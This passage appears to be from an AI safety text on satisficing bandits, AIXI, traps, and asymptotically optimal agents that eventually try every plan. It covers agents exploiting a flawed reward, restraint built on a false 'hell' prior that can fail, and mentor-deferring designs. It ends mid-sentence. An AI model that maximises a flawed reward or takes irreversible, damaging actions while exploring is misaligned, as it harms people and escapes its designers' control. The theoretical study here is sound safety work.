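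The agent chooses from a list of actions, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward around a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. In every round the agent pulls one arm, and the reward it collects is also evidence about that arm's average. A website choosing between advertisements faces this problem, because it can find out how well an advertisement sells only by showing it. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is the difference between the best arm's average and the chosen arm's average, summed over all rounds. An agent that pulls an arm averaging 0.5 for 100 rounds, when the best arm averages 0.8, has a regret of 30.

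### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is still widely used to choose arms. The agent keeps a probability distribution for each arm's average reward. In each round it draws one value at random from each distribution, pulls the arm with the highest value, and updates its beliefs from the reward it receives.

Suppose the agent knows that arm A pays out half the time, while arm B's payout rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. A rate drawn at random from that range beats 0.5 half the time, so the agent starts by pulling B with probability 0.5. If B pays out in only 2 of its first 10 pulls, the probability that it is better than A falls to about 3%, and so does the agent's chance of pulling it. If B pays out in 8 of the 10, both probabilities are about 97%. In general, the agent pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence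 so far. It explores less as it becomes surer which arm is best.

### Why looking for the best arm can be ruinous

Searching for the best arm works well when there are few arms, but it can fail badly when there are many. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, start with a case where the arms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a single pull reveals an arm's value exactly. One arm in ten is within 0.1 of the top, so an agent that tries arms in order needs 10 draws on average to find one. Getting within 0.01 takes 100 draws on average. If there are many arms, neither figure depends on the exact number. But an agent that has tried a thousand arms out of a million has at most a 0.1% chance of having found the best one, and if there are infinitely many arms, it never will.

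With infinitely many arms, Thompson sampling does no better than pulling arms at random. Some untried arm is always better than every arm the agent has tried, so the agent pulls a new one in every round, even after finding an arm worth 0.99. Its average reward therefore stays at 0.5.

To put a price on this, Russo and Van Roy discount later rewards. A reward t rounds ahead counts αᵗ as much as one now, where α is a little below 1, so all future rounds together count as 1/(1 − α) rounds. Thompson sampling loses half a unit per round, for a total of 1/(2(1 − α)). Now take an agent that keeps the first arm within ε of the top. Its search costs it at most 1/(2ε), and afterwards it loses ε/2 per round on average, so its regret is at most

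$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

The best tolerance is ε = √(1 − α), which reduces the total to 1/√(1 − α). When the future counts as 100 rounds, the tolerance is 0.1 and the regret is at most 10, compared with 50 for Thompson sampling. When it counts as 10,000 rounds, the tolerance is 0.01 and the regret is at most 100, compared with 5,000.

The tolerance therefore shrinks as the agent becomes more patient, and an agent that expected to use its answer for a billion rounds would have little reason to stop early. The agent in this calculation settles because searching takes time, and a maximizer of discounted reward would settle for the same reason. With a satisficer or quantilizer, by contrast, the designer imposes mildness because the agent's goal may be wrong.

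### Aiming for the first good arm

In ordinary Thompson sampling, the learning target (what the agent sets out to learn) is the best arm. Russo and Van Roy replace it with the first arm on the list whose average is within D of the best. Their algorithm, satisficing Thompson sampling, also handles noisy rewards, where one pull isn't enough to determine an arm's average reward. For each arm it has tried, the agent draws a random value from its beliefs about that arm. It then pulls the earliest of these arms whose draw is within D of the top. If no draw is high enough, it tries a new arm. When D = 0, the algorithm is the same as ordinary Thompson sampling.

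A good enough arm takes less information to identify than the best one. Identifying the best of a million equally promising arms takes 20 bits, and the number rises without limit as arms are added. Identifying the first arm within 0.1 of the top takes only 4.7 bits, and the first within 0.01 takes 8.1, no matter how many arms there are.

Russo and Van Roy turn this saving into a general limit on regret. Let R* be the best arm's average and R̃ the average of the target arm Ã, and let I(Ã; θ) be the information about the arms, θ, that the agent needs in order to identify the target. Then

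$$\text{Regret}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[R^*-\tilde R]}{1-\alpha}\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma\, I(\tilde A;\theta)}{1-\alpha^2}}$$

The first term is the loss from settling for the target instead of the best arm, and the second is the loss while finding the target. Γ, the information ratio, is an average over rounds of the squared shortfall from the target divided by the information gained about it. The proof relies on there being a limited amount to learn about the target. If Γ is small, the agent must learn something about the target in every round with a large shortfall, so there can't be many such rounds. A lower target raises the first term and reduces the second. The authors also prove that when arms are unlimited and rewards are noisy, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

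In simulations with 250 arms, 500 rounds and a tolerance of 0.05, regret per round fell much faster early on for satisficing Thompson sampling than for ordinary Thompson sampling, with or without noise. A further test used 400 arms that shared two yes-or-no features, as advertisements might share a celebrity or a bright background. Over the first 50 rounds, satisficing Thompson sampling averaged a reward of 1.21 per round. A satisficing version that ignored the features averaged 0.79, and ordinary Thompson sampling, which used the features but aimed for the best arm, averaged 0.67.

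The winning agent in that last test still maximized over features and settled for good enough only in what was peculiar to each arm. Its target was the first good enough arm among those with the best possible features. This was sensible because learning about two features is much quicker than learning about 400 separate arms.

### The fewest bits for a tolerable loss

Russo and Van Roy use rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for compressing data, to ask whether there is a best way to settle for a less than optimal option. The theory gives the shortest possible description of something, such as a picture, when a certain amount of blurring is acceptable. In a decision problem, the description is of the state of the world, and lost reward takes the place of blurring. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits about the world that an agent needs to act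 with an average loss of at most D. Russo and Van Roy compare this to an outpost reporting to a command center. The outpost has weather readings and full transcripts of intercepted messages, but it has to send only what affects the command center's orders.

Suppose one of four arms gives a reward of 1, the other three give nothing, and each is equally likely to be the rewarding one. An agent needs 2 bits to be sure of the right arm. With no bits it has to guess, and it misses three times in four. If it can tolerate missing one time in four, it could learn the full answer two thirds of the time and guess otherwise, which takes 1.33 bits on average. The theory gives a rule that misses just as often but needs only 0.79 bits. This rule picks the rewarding arm with probability 3/4 and each of the others with probability 1/12.

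The number of bits a learner needs doesn't determine how much reward it must give up to get them. Russo and Van Roy point out that every bit takes the same resources to send over a communication channel, while a learner may have to sacrifice far more reward to find out one fact than another. Γ measures this difference.

### Agents that compute their own target

In satisficing Thompson sampling, the designer has to choose the target by hand, which requires knowing a good deal about the problem. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, give this job to the agent. In every round, it looks for the target Ã that minimizes

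$$I(\mathcal{E};\tilde A)\;+\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar r(A^*)-\bar r(\tilde A))^2\big]$$

The first term is the information about the environment ℰ that the target requires, given what the agent already knows. The second is the average squared gap between the best arm's reward and the target's, multiplied by a number β that the designer sets. In the four-arm example, β = 0 gives a blind guess, and a very large β gives the best arm. If information is measured in nats, a β of about 2.2 gives the rule that finds the paying arm three times in four.

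To find the target, the agent draws 64 possible versions of the environment from its beliefs. It starts with a rule that picks arms at random and improves the rule up to 100 times. Each step shifts probability toward arms that do well in a given version and toward arms that the rule already picks often across all versions. The second shift reduces the number of bits the agent needs, because choosing an arm that is good enough in many versions takes little information. The agent then picks one version at random and pulls an arm according to the rule for that version.

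Arumugam and Van Roy compared this agent with Thompson sampling on bandits with up to 250 arms. Rewards were 0 or 1 in some bandits and followed a bell curve in others. With β near zero the agent behaved almost randomly, and with β very large it matched Thompson sampling. At many values in between, it found a good enough arm in fewer rounds than it would have needed to find the best one. At some values, it also found the best arm with less regret than Thompson sampling. The researchers then let β change with the agent's knowledge, so that the agent aims higher once it has resolved most of its uncertainty. With 50 arms, this improved results markedly when rewards were 0 or 1 and marginally when they followed a bell curve.

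Once an agent has chosen a target, it must still decide how to learn about it. Thompson sampling doesn't consider what a pull would reveal, so it hardly experiments in the sense of choosing actions for the information they provide. Suppose one of 1,000 arms gives a reward of 1 and the agent doesn't know which. An extra arm gives no reward but displays the number of the winning arm. Thompson sampling never pulls the extra arm, because that arm has no chance of being the best.

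Information-directed sampling, which chooses arms to minimize the squared expected regret divided by the expected information gain, does pull the extra arm. That arm has a regret of 1 and a gain of about 10 bits, so its ratio is 0.1. An ordinary arm has a regret of 0.999 and a gain of only 0.011 bits, for a ratio of nearly 90. In *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), Arumugam and Van Roy combine this method with computed targets, so that the agent measures regret and information gain relative to its own target instead of the best arm.

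The experiments compared four agents on bandits with 50 arms, using Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling, each with and without a computed target. Of the two agents with computed targets, the one using information-directed sampling did better, and its lead grew as β rose. Adding a computed target to information-directed sampling brought small gains when rewards were 0 or 1 and none when they followed a bell curve. The researchers suggest that their agents' starting beliefs may have been too accurate to leave much room for improvement. The evidence that computed targets help is much stronger in comparison with Thompson sampling than with ordinary information-directed sampling, which already seeks information efficiently.

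*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from bandits to neural networks that choose long sequences of actions. Its agent computes a separate target action in each situation, based on its uncertainty about each action's long-run value. In one test, three rivers meet at the starting point, and the largest reward is at the head of the river with the strongest current. Depending on β, the agents settled for a smaller reward up an easier river or went on to master the hardest one. Again, agents with one value of β reached the best behavior faster than the ordinary method did. The tests were small, the agent needs more computing at every step, and β has to be tuned for each problem.

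### Meeting a fixed standard

These agents measure their shortfall from the best arm. Another line of work, very active in 2026, fixes a standard S in advance and counts only shortfalls from S, whose total is called the satisficing regret. If S is 0.8, each pull of an arm that averages 0.7 adds 0.1 to this regret. Pulling an arm that averages 0.95 adds nothing, and its surplus can't make up for earlier shortfalls.

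An agent can explore much less if it seeks a good enough arm rather than the best one. According to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), an agent that seeks the best arm has to keep checking the others, so its regret must grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the agent seeks only a good enough arm, its total regret can stay bounded however long it runs.

*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) presents SELECT, an algorithm that achieves this for a wide range of problems. SELECT first runs an ordinary bandit learner for a while and picks an arm at random from those the learner pulled. It pulls this arm many times to collect evidence, then keeps pulling it as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward stays above the standard S. If the estimate drops below S, SELECT starts again with a longer search. With K arms, if the best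 one beats S by Δ, total satisficing regret is at most about K/Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Lowering the standard so that the best arm beats it by 0.1 instead of 0.01 therefore cuts the bound roughly tenfold.

SELECT searches with an ordinary learner built to find the best arm, but it settles for a good enough one by stopping the learner early and testing what it found against the standard S. When no arm reaches S, SELECT still does about as well as the learner would have done alone, because it relies on that learner to search. In simulations of avocado pricing based on real sales data, it beat every alternative tested, whether or not any price could meet the standard.

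Other satisficing rules work less well when no arm can meet the standard, S. A standard below the best arm's average saves experiments, but one set too high can make an agent experiment forever. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies a rule that multiplies each arm's share of past pulls by its average reward minus S, then pulls the arm with the highest result. If S is 0.9 and two arms average 0.8 and 0.6, both results are negative. The rule keeps them level by pulling the better arm three quarters of the time and the worse one a quarter of the time, so it never settles on either. Adjusting S in light of the evidence reduced regret in the paper's simulations.

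A fixed standard also loses much of its advantage if the world changes. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) prove in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* that if the arms' averages change even once, at a time the agent doesn't know, satisficing regret must in general grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds again. A plausible reason is that the agent has to watch for signs that its arm is no longer good enough, and in a longer run it needs stronger evidence to avoid false alarms. The regret can stay constant if some arm is always good enough and no good enough arm ever stops being so. For stable settings, *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) extends the constant bound to choosing several arms at once, to assign radio beams to users.

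### What the agent still maximizes

An agent that settles for a good enough arm needs less experimentation. But computing a learning target is a full optimization problem, which involves searching over every possible rule for matching arms to environments and scoring each rule by the agent's own reward.

The formula in Arumugam and Van Roy also penalizes only information the agent still lacks. Suppose the agent already knows that one arm averages 0.95 and another averages 1. Neither choice requires any more information, so the first term is zero for both, and for any β above zero the arm that averages 1 minimizes the formula. The agent therefore settles for a good enough arm only while it is uncertain about the arms, and chooses the best one once it knows them. With the older target, the first arm within 0.1 of the top, the agent would still choose the 0.95 arm if it came first on the list.

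This matters if the reward is flawed, as in the earlier example where one plan in a thousand scores highest by exploiting a flaw. Suppose each plan is an arm. Russo and Van Roy note that the order of the list is arbitrary and could be random. An agent that tries arms in random order and keeps the first one that scores in the top tenth picks the flawed arm one time in a hundred, as the quantilizer did. If an agent that computes its target ever learns every arm's reward, it picks the flawed arm every time, like a maximizer.

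When the arms are a short, fixed list, the damage is limited because the agent can only pull an arm on that list, however hard it optimizes its target. If the designer has checked that each arm is acceptable, an agent that looks for the cleverest way to learn about them poses little risk. The agent can use the extra arm that displays the winner's number only because someone put it on the list.

The protection here comes from the list, and it weakens as the list grows. SELECT works with infinitely many arms, such as every possible price, which nobody could check one by one. In one of the grid worlds that Arumugam and colleagues use, the agent has only three moves, but an episode can last 100 steps, which allows 3¹⁰⁰ sequences. The designer has approved the individual moves but not these sequences.

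Experiments in standard bandits are also low-risk because pulling an arm doesn't change any of the arms, so the worst an experiment can do is waste a round. Arumugam and Van Roy state this assumption in their first paper, which rules out delayed consequences. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, relax it a little by giving the agent a limited supply of resources that pulls use up. Once any resource runs out, the agent can only wait and earns nothing. They show that satisficing regret can still stay constant if some good enough policy fits within the budget and the agent holds back a reserve. But their agent knows its budget and sees what each pull consumes, so it can tell when it is running low.

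A standard bandit has no traps, which are states from which an agent can't return to its earlier options. Suppose one arm in a hundred is a trap that looks like any other arm until the agent pulls it. If one arm in ten is good enough, an agent that tries arms until it finds a good one hits a trap first about 9% of the time. If only one in a hundred is good enough, it hits a trap first half the time. An agent that insists on the best of infinitely many arms is certain to hit a trap eventually.

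## Universal agents that stop exploring or try everything

A bandit learner knows that its world has a fixed list of arms that pulling doesn't change. Theorists have also studied agents that assume almost nothing about their world except that a computer could simulate it. Such worlds can contain traps. An agent that explores only when it expects to benefit from it will at some point stop, perhaps just short of finding something much better. But if an agent explores enough to guarantee that it will eventually act as well as possible, it will in time try everything, including things that can destroy it.

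### AIXI

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At every step it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It begins with a hypothesis for every computable environment, meaning every rule a program could follow to turn the agent's past actions into observations and rewards, with or without an element of chance. A hypothesis ν whose shortest program is K(ν) bits long gets a starting weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), so a world that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. These starting weights are the agent's prior. AIXI updates them by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and follows the policy π with the highest weighted average value:

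$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid \text{history})\,V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here w is the current weight of a hypothesis, and V is the total future reward the policy would bring if the hypothesis were true. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled so that a steady reward of 0.5 gives a V of 0.5.

No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, so it serves as an ideal. It is appealing partly because it needs no separate rule for experiments. It runs an experiment if the value of the information, measured in expected reward, exceeds the reward it gives up by experimenting. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI explores while it is uncertain and exploring looks useful, and stops once it is certain enough. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though others may do better in particular worlds.

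Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI's estimate of how much reward its own policy will bring converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take aren't guaranteed to.

### Worlds with traps

Much of the theory of learning by trial and error assumes that an agent's world is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can undo every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that this simplification is unusually risky. An algorithm that assumes a convenient kind of noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one that assumes a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because the assumption rules out catastrophes.

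*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a simple example of what traps do. An agent must choose between two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to a reward of 0 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. The agent has no evidence before it chooses and cannot go back afterwards. Whatever rule it uses to choose, in at least one of these worlds its expected loss is at least half a unit of reward per step, compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. Therefore, no agent can achieve low regret in every world with traps.

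If the agent could walk back out of the wrong door, it would lose only a few steps. Leike proves more generally that if a world lets an agent recover from its mistakes, the agent's foresight meets some mild conditions, and the agent eventually acts well from its current position, then its regret per step shrinks to zero. In a world with traps, an agent can act perfectly from its current position and still have lost nearly all the reward it could have earned.

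### The agent that stops exploring

Cohen and colleagues use a small version of AIXI to illustrate how a Bayesian agent gives up on exploration. The agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the rewards never starting, 1/4 to their starting at step 0, 1/12 at step 1, 1/24 at step 2, and so on. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as one a step earlier, so the present step carries a tenth of the total weight.

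If the agent always presses the safe button, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries the other button once, at step 0, and goes back to the safe one if that fails. With probability 1/4 it gets 1 forever. Otherwise it gets nothing for one step and 0.5 afterwards, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. On average,

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.45=0.5875$$

The best possible plan is worth at least this much, so the agent must explore early on.

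Now suppose it tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every hypothesis in which the button had started paying by then. "Never" now has a probability of 102/103, which leaves 1/103 for all later starting times together. Even if the button were sure to be working by the next try, provided it ever works, a plan that tries it again is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455$$

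This is below 0.5, so the agent presses the safe button from then on. Waiting doesn't help, because the chance that the other button has started paying can't rise above 1/103 without another try. If that button does start paying at step 200, the agent will collect half of what it could have had, and it will see no sign of a problem, since the safe button pays exactly what it expected.

By the same arithmetic, how long the agent keeps trying depends heavily on its patience. One more try is worthwhile only if the chance that the button now works is above 1/11, and a failure at step 10 already keeps it below that. If each reward counted 0.999 times as much as the one before, the loss from a try would be far smaller relative to future rewards, and a chance of 1 in 1,001 would be enough. The agent might then keep trying for about a thousand steps, but it would still stop.

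Agents can stop exploring in other cases too. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would do as well as possible on average in the long run, but *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. Orseau named the cause the "good enough effect". Leike's version of the proof uses a world where staying put gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while exploring means a detour with no reward for almost as far ahead as the agent cares. Suppose AIXI took such detours infinitely often. At the start of each one, its true expected future reward would be close to zero, and because its predictions about its own policy converge to the truth, it would come to expect almost no reward.

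But AIXI's belief in the true world never falls below its starting weight, w. In that world it could have 0.5 by staying put, so it always has a plan that it expects to be worth at least w/2. Because it maximizes expected value, it never chooses a plan that it expects to be worth less than that, and so it takes only finitely many detours. Some other computable world looks the same up to the last detour, after which the detour leads to a reward of 1. In that world AIXI loses half a unit per step forever.

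### Priors that forbid experiments

Leike and Hutter show that some priors prevent AIXI from trying even a single experiment. They start with any policy that a program can carry out, such as "always press the safe button", and add one hypothesis to AIXI's usual ones. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves just as AIXI would otherwise expect for as long as AIXI follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once AIXI departs from it. Leike and Hutter call that outcome hell, and they call a prior dogmatic if it gives this hypothesis most of the weight.

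For example, suppose the hell hypothesis has about 99% of the weight and the usual hypotheses together have about 1%. While the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so no observation can change their relative weights. Departing from the policy has a value of 0 if the hell hypothesis is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most about 0.01. AIXI follows the policy as long as the policy's expected value is higher than that. If the policy is to guess a sequence of bits and get only every third one right, AIXI will keep following it and score 1/3, although tossing a coin would score 1/2.

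Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a prior natural. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so each language gives AIXI a different prior. This hardly matters for an agent that only predicts, because changing the language changes its total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee, since the wrong language can stop it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it.

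Excluding languages that are hard to translate into a standard one doesn't help much, because someone still has to choose the standard. Translation can also be easy in one direction. With the weights above, a program written in the ordinary language needs only about 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, whose results depend on the language.

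An AIXI agent that cares only about its next reward escapes this problem. It predicts sequences well under any of these priors, because the threat of zero reward forever doesn't affect its choices. The more an agent values future rewards, the more a threat to them can deter it from experimenting.

### As good as possible from here

A natural remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. The usual aim is asymptotic optimality, a guarantee that the agent in the end acts as well as is possible from wherever it then stands. Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions. Let V* be the highest value any policy could achieve from the agent's position at step t, and let V be the value of the agent's own policy from there. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to vanish, and weak asymptotic optimality requires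 the average gap to vanish:

$$V^*_t-V_t\to 0\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big(V^*_k-V_k\big)\to 0$$

Both standards require this with probability 1 in every computable environment. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It does so only 20 times in the first million steps, so its average gap goes to zero and it meets the weak standard in this environment. It fails the strong standard because the gap is just as large at every bad pull.

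Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, not with the best policy from the start. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) observe in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that an agent is asymptotically optimal even if it destroys itself at the first step and gets 0 reward whatever it does afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter made the same point about an agent that walks into an inescapable hell, and thought this unavoidable for any learner in a world with traps. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a weak standard, which makes the amount of exploration it requires more surprising.

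Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard under any ordinary way of discounting future rewards. It would have to keep returning to unpromising actions for long stretches, and each planned stretch would again lower its expected reward below the best possible. An agent that explores at random can avoid this by letting its chance of exploring fall toward zero. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 14 times in the first million steps and never stops exploring completely.

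Even that isn't enough in every computable world. Suppose something happens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent must be exploring at one of those steps to notice it. Its chances of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so it can expect to explore at just one of them and may well miss them all. An agent could instead explore at a fixed rate forever, but then it can never act quite optimally. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that for a variant of AIXI that explores this way and predicts the value of its own actions, the gap between its performance and the optimum shrinks to a size that depends on the rate of exploration.

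Leike proves that Thompson sampling achieves a form of asymptotic optimality in general environments. Even without traps, though, its search for the best option can lose more reward than it gains, as it can in bandits with very many arms.

### BayesExp and Inq

Two other agents get their guarantee by pursuing information gain directly. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed and Leike revised, calculates how much it can expect to learn by following the most informative plan for about as long as it looks ahead. If that amount is above a threshold, it follows the plan for the whole period. If not, it acts like AIXI for one step, then checks again. The threshold falls slowly toward zero, so BayesExp eventually pursues even very small amounts of information. It is weakly asymptotically optimal provided that how far it looks ahead doesn't grow too fast.

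Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the agent in the 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues, and it meets the strong standard if its foresight stays bounded. It considers expeditions, which are exploratory plans of m steps chosen to maximize expected information gain. At each step it may start an expedition or take the next step of one it could have started earlier. It does so with probability

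$$\rho=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\times\text{expected information gain}\right\}$$

where η is a constant that sets how inquisitive it is. Otherwise it acts like AIXI.

The first term in the brackets keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, and it makes long expeditions rare. A one-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/2, and each step of a two-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/12. Inq has to draw each step anew, because it doesn't commit to finishing an expedition. For an expedition of ten steps, each draw has a probability of at most 1/1,100, so the chance of drawing all ten in a row is less than 1 in 10³⁰, which is still enough over an infinite life.

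Both agents explore less and less because their prior has finite entropy, which limits the total information they can expect to gain. If the entropy were 20 bits, the agent could expect to go on at most 200 separate expeditions with an expected gain of at least a tenth of a bit each. In the long run, Inq can learn little more from any course of action, so it predicts the results of all of them accurately and can choose the best.

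An information-seeking agent of this kind seeks information regardless of its use. AIXI leaves the second button alone because another try isn't worth the lost reward, but BayesExp tries it again whenever the expected gain in bits is above the threshold. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take some exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to lose a great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous.

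### Curiosity killed or incapacitated the cat

In a 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out all his life. An asymptotically optimal agent can't leave such a question untested.

Their theorem covers any event that an agent might cause. With probability 1, an agent that meets the strong standard either causes the event or loses access to it. An event stays accessible if the agent infinitely often reaches some recognizable situation from which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that has lost access to it as incapacitated. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital, where even a pen gives people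 the capacity to destroy themselves. An agent that can no longer harm itself by any means has probably lost the ability to do much else.

The theorem depends on the No Heaven assumption that no course of action in the real world brings rewards approaching the maximum forever. The maximum reward may still occur at times, even infinitely often. Without the assumption, an agent that had found such a course of action could stop exploring.

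The main step in the proof is the "try everything" lemma. In any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often. Suppose the situation is standing next to a lever and the plan is to pull it. The agent pulls it five times, with poor results, and never pulls it again. Imagine a second world identical to the real one except that a sixth pull brings a reward of 1 forever. If a program can simulate the real world, another program can simulate this one by also counting the pulls.

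Since the agent never makes the sixth pull, it receives the same observations in both worlds and behaves the same way in both. In the second world, the best possible value is 1 whenever the agent stands next to the lever. The agent's own value is the same as in the real world, where the No Heaven assumption keeps it below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there. But we assumed it was asymptotically optimal in every computable world, so it must pull the lever a sixth time. The same argument applies to every later pull.

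Cohen and colleagues extend this argument to plans of any length, one step at a time. As shown above, the agent takes the first step of any plan infinitely often. Each time, it is one step away from completing the first two steps. If it completed them only finitely often, another imaginary world could have paradise follow the next completion.

The theorem holds because, if destruction stays accessible, some plan has at least a fixed chance of causing it, and the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Over infinitely many attempts, its chance of survival is zero. A similar proof works for the weak standard, but it requires the dangerous situation to recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

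AIXI avoids this because it weighs the value of the imagined paradise by its probability. After five bad pulls, it still gives the second world some probability, but too little to justify a sixth pull. An asymptotically optimal agent can't dismiss a world for being improbable, because its guarantee has to hold even if that world is the real one.

The theorem applies to flooding a town just as it does to destroying the agent, if the agent keeps having the opportunity. Such an agent will eventually do every kind of damage that stays within its reach, however little it expects to gain.

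Cohen and colleagues also tested approximate versions of BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling in a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. Each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three agents explored until they fell into traps. In the 2019 paper, Inq had performed at least as well as the other two in a similar grid without traps. These agents looked only six steps ahead and knew what kinds of squares to expect, so the test doesn't confirm the theorem, which is about every computable world. It does show that irreversible mistakes can make an otherwise successful strategy disastrous.

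### Ways around the theorem

The theorem gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed. It applies to an infinite lifetime, and an agent that completes certain expeditions less than once in 10³⁰ attempts could run for a very long time without harm. The theorem also covers only agents guaranteed to explore enough to act optimally in every computable world. An agent that explores a good deal, but less than that, may or may not come to harm.

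One way to avoid this dilemma is to have the agent consider fewer worlds. If it assumes that the lever always does the same thing, it can learn what it needs from a few pulls and has no reason to suspect that the sixth might lead to paradise. The proof then fails because the agent no longer has to do well in the imaginary world. Leike and Hutter note that in finite worlds where every mistake can be undone, even a plain Bayesian agent becomes strongly asymptotically optimal if it looks further and further ahead as time passes. But the designer has to be right about the world, because the guarantee no longer applies if the lever's behavior changes or there are traps.

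Another approach is to set a weaker goal. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent named Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

People can also make the environment safer instead of changing the agent. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents, who try to ensure that a child can break an arm but not a neck. If every deadly danger is out of reach, the theorem still holds, because the agent counts as incapacitated once destruction is inaccessible, but the word is harsh for an agent that has only been kept safe. They accept that it doesn't suit a chess program, which can't destroy itself and is no worse off for that. How bad incapacitation is therefore depends on why destruction became inaccessible, since fencing off a cliff does the agent no harm but locking it in a box does.

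### Caution that is still maximization

Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's decision to stop exploring looks reasonable given their theorem. The agent with the buttons settles for 0.5 and leaves the unknown button alone because it expects every alternative to be worse. This resembles mildness, but a satisficer would settle because 0.5 is enough, while AIXI will take enormous risks for a small gain if its estimates change.

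Suppose AIXI receives a steady reward of 0.5 and faces a closed door. It believes there is a 60% chance that opening the door will bring a reward of 1 forever and a 40% chance that it will bring 0 forever. Opening the door has an expected reward of 0.6, so AIXI opens it, accepting a 40% chance of getting no reward forever to raise its expected reward by 0.1. If it put the chance of success at 45%, it would never open the door. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 could leave the door shut in both cases. A quantilizer's base distribution would limit how often it opened the door.

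Like the pink-car agent, AIXI counts only harm that lowers its own reward. When it does experiment, it searches all possible plans for the one with the highest expected reward.

A designer might deliberately build the dogmatic prior around a policy of ordinary, harmless actions. AIXI would then follow that policy because it would believe that any deviation leads to hell. But this restraint would depend on a false belief, and it could fail in two ways. If the policy's expected value ever fell below the small value that AIXI still assigns to deviating, AIXI might abandon the policy. And if a fault made AIXI deviate and it then received any reward, that reward would refute the hell hypothesis, and AIXI would go back to maximizing under its usual prior.

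## Agents that leave exploration to a mentor

In several designs, the agent decides when it needs to learn something, and a mentor decides what to do. The mentor is a trusted person or policy that sometimes chooses actions for the agent. These designs respond to the theorem that an agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable world will try everything, including actions that can destroy it.

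### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues proposed Mentee alongside that theorem. Like AIXI, it starts with beliefs about every computable world. It also has beliefs about which policy the mentor follows, and it updates these only when the mentor acts. When it isn't deferring to the mentor, it maximizes expected reward.

To decide whether to defer, Mentee estimates how many bits it would learn from m steps of mentorship, for every length m. Information about the world and information about the mentor both count. Its chance of deferring is

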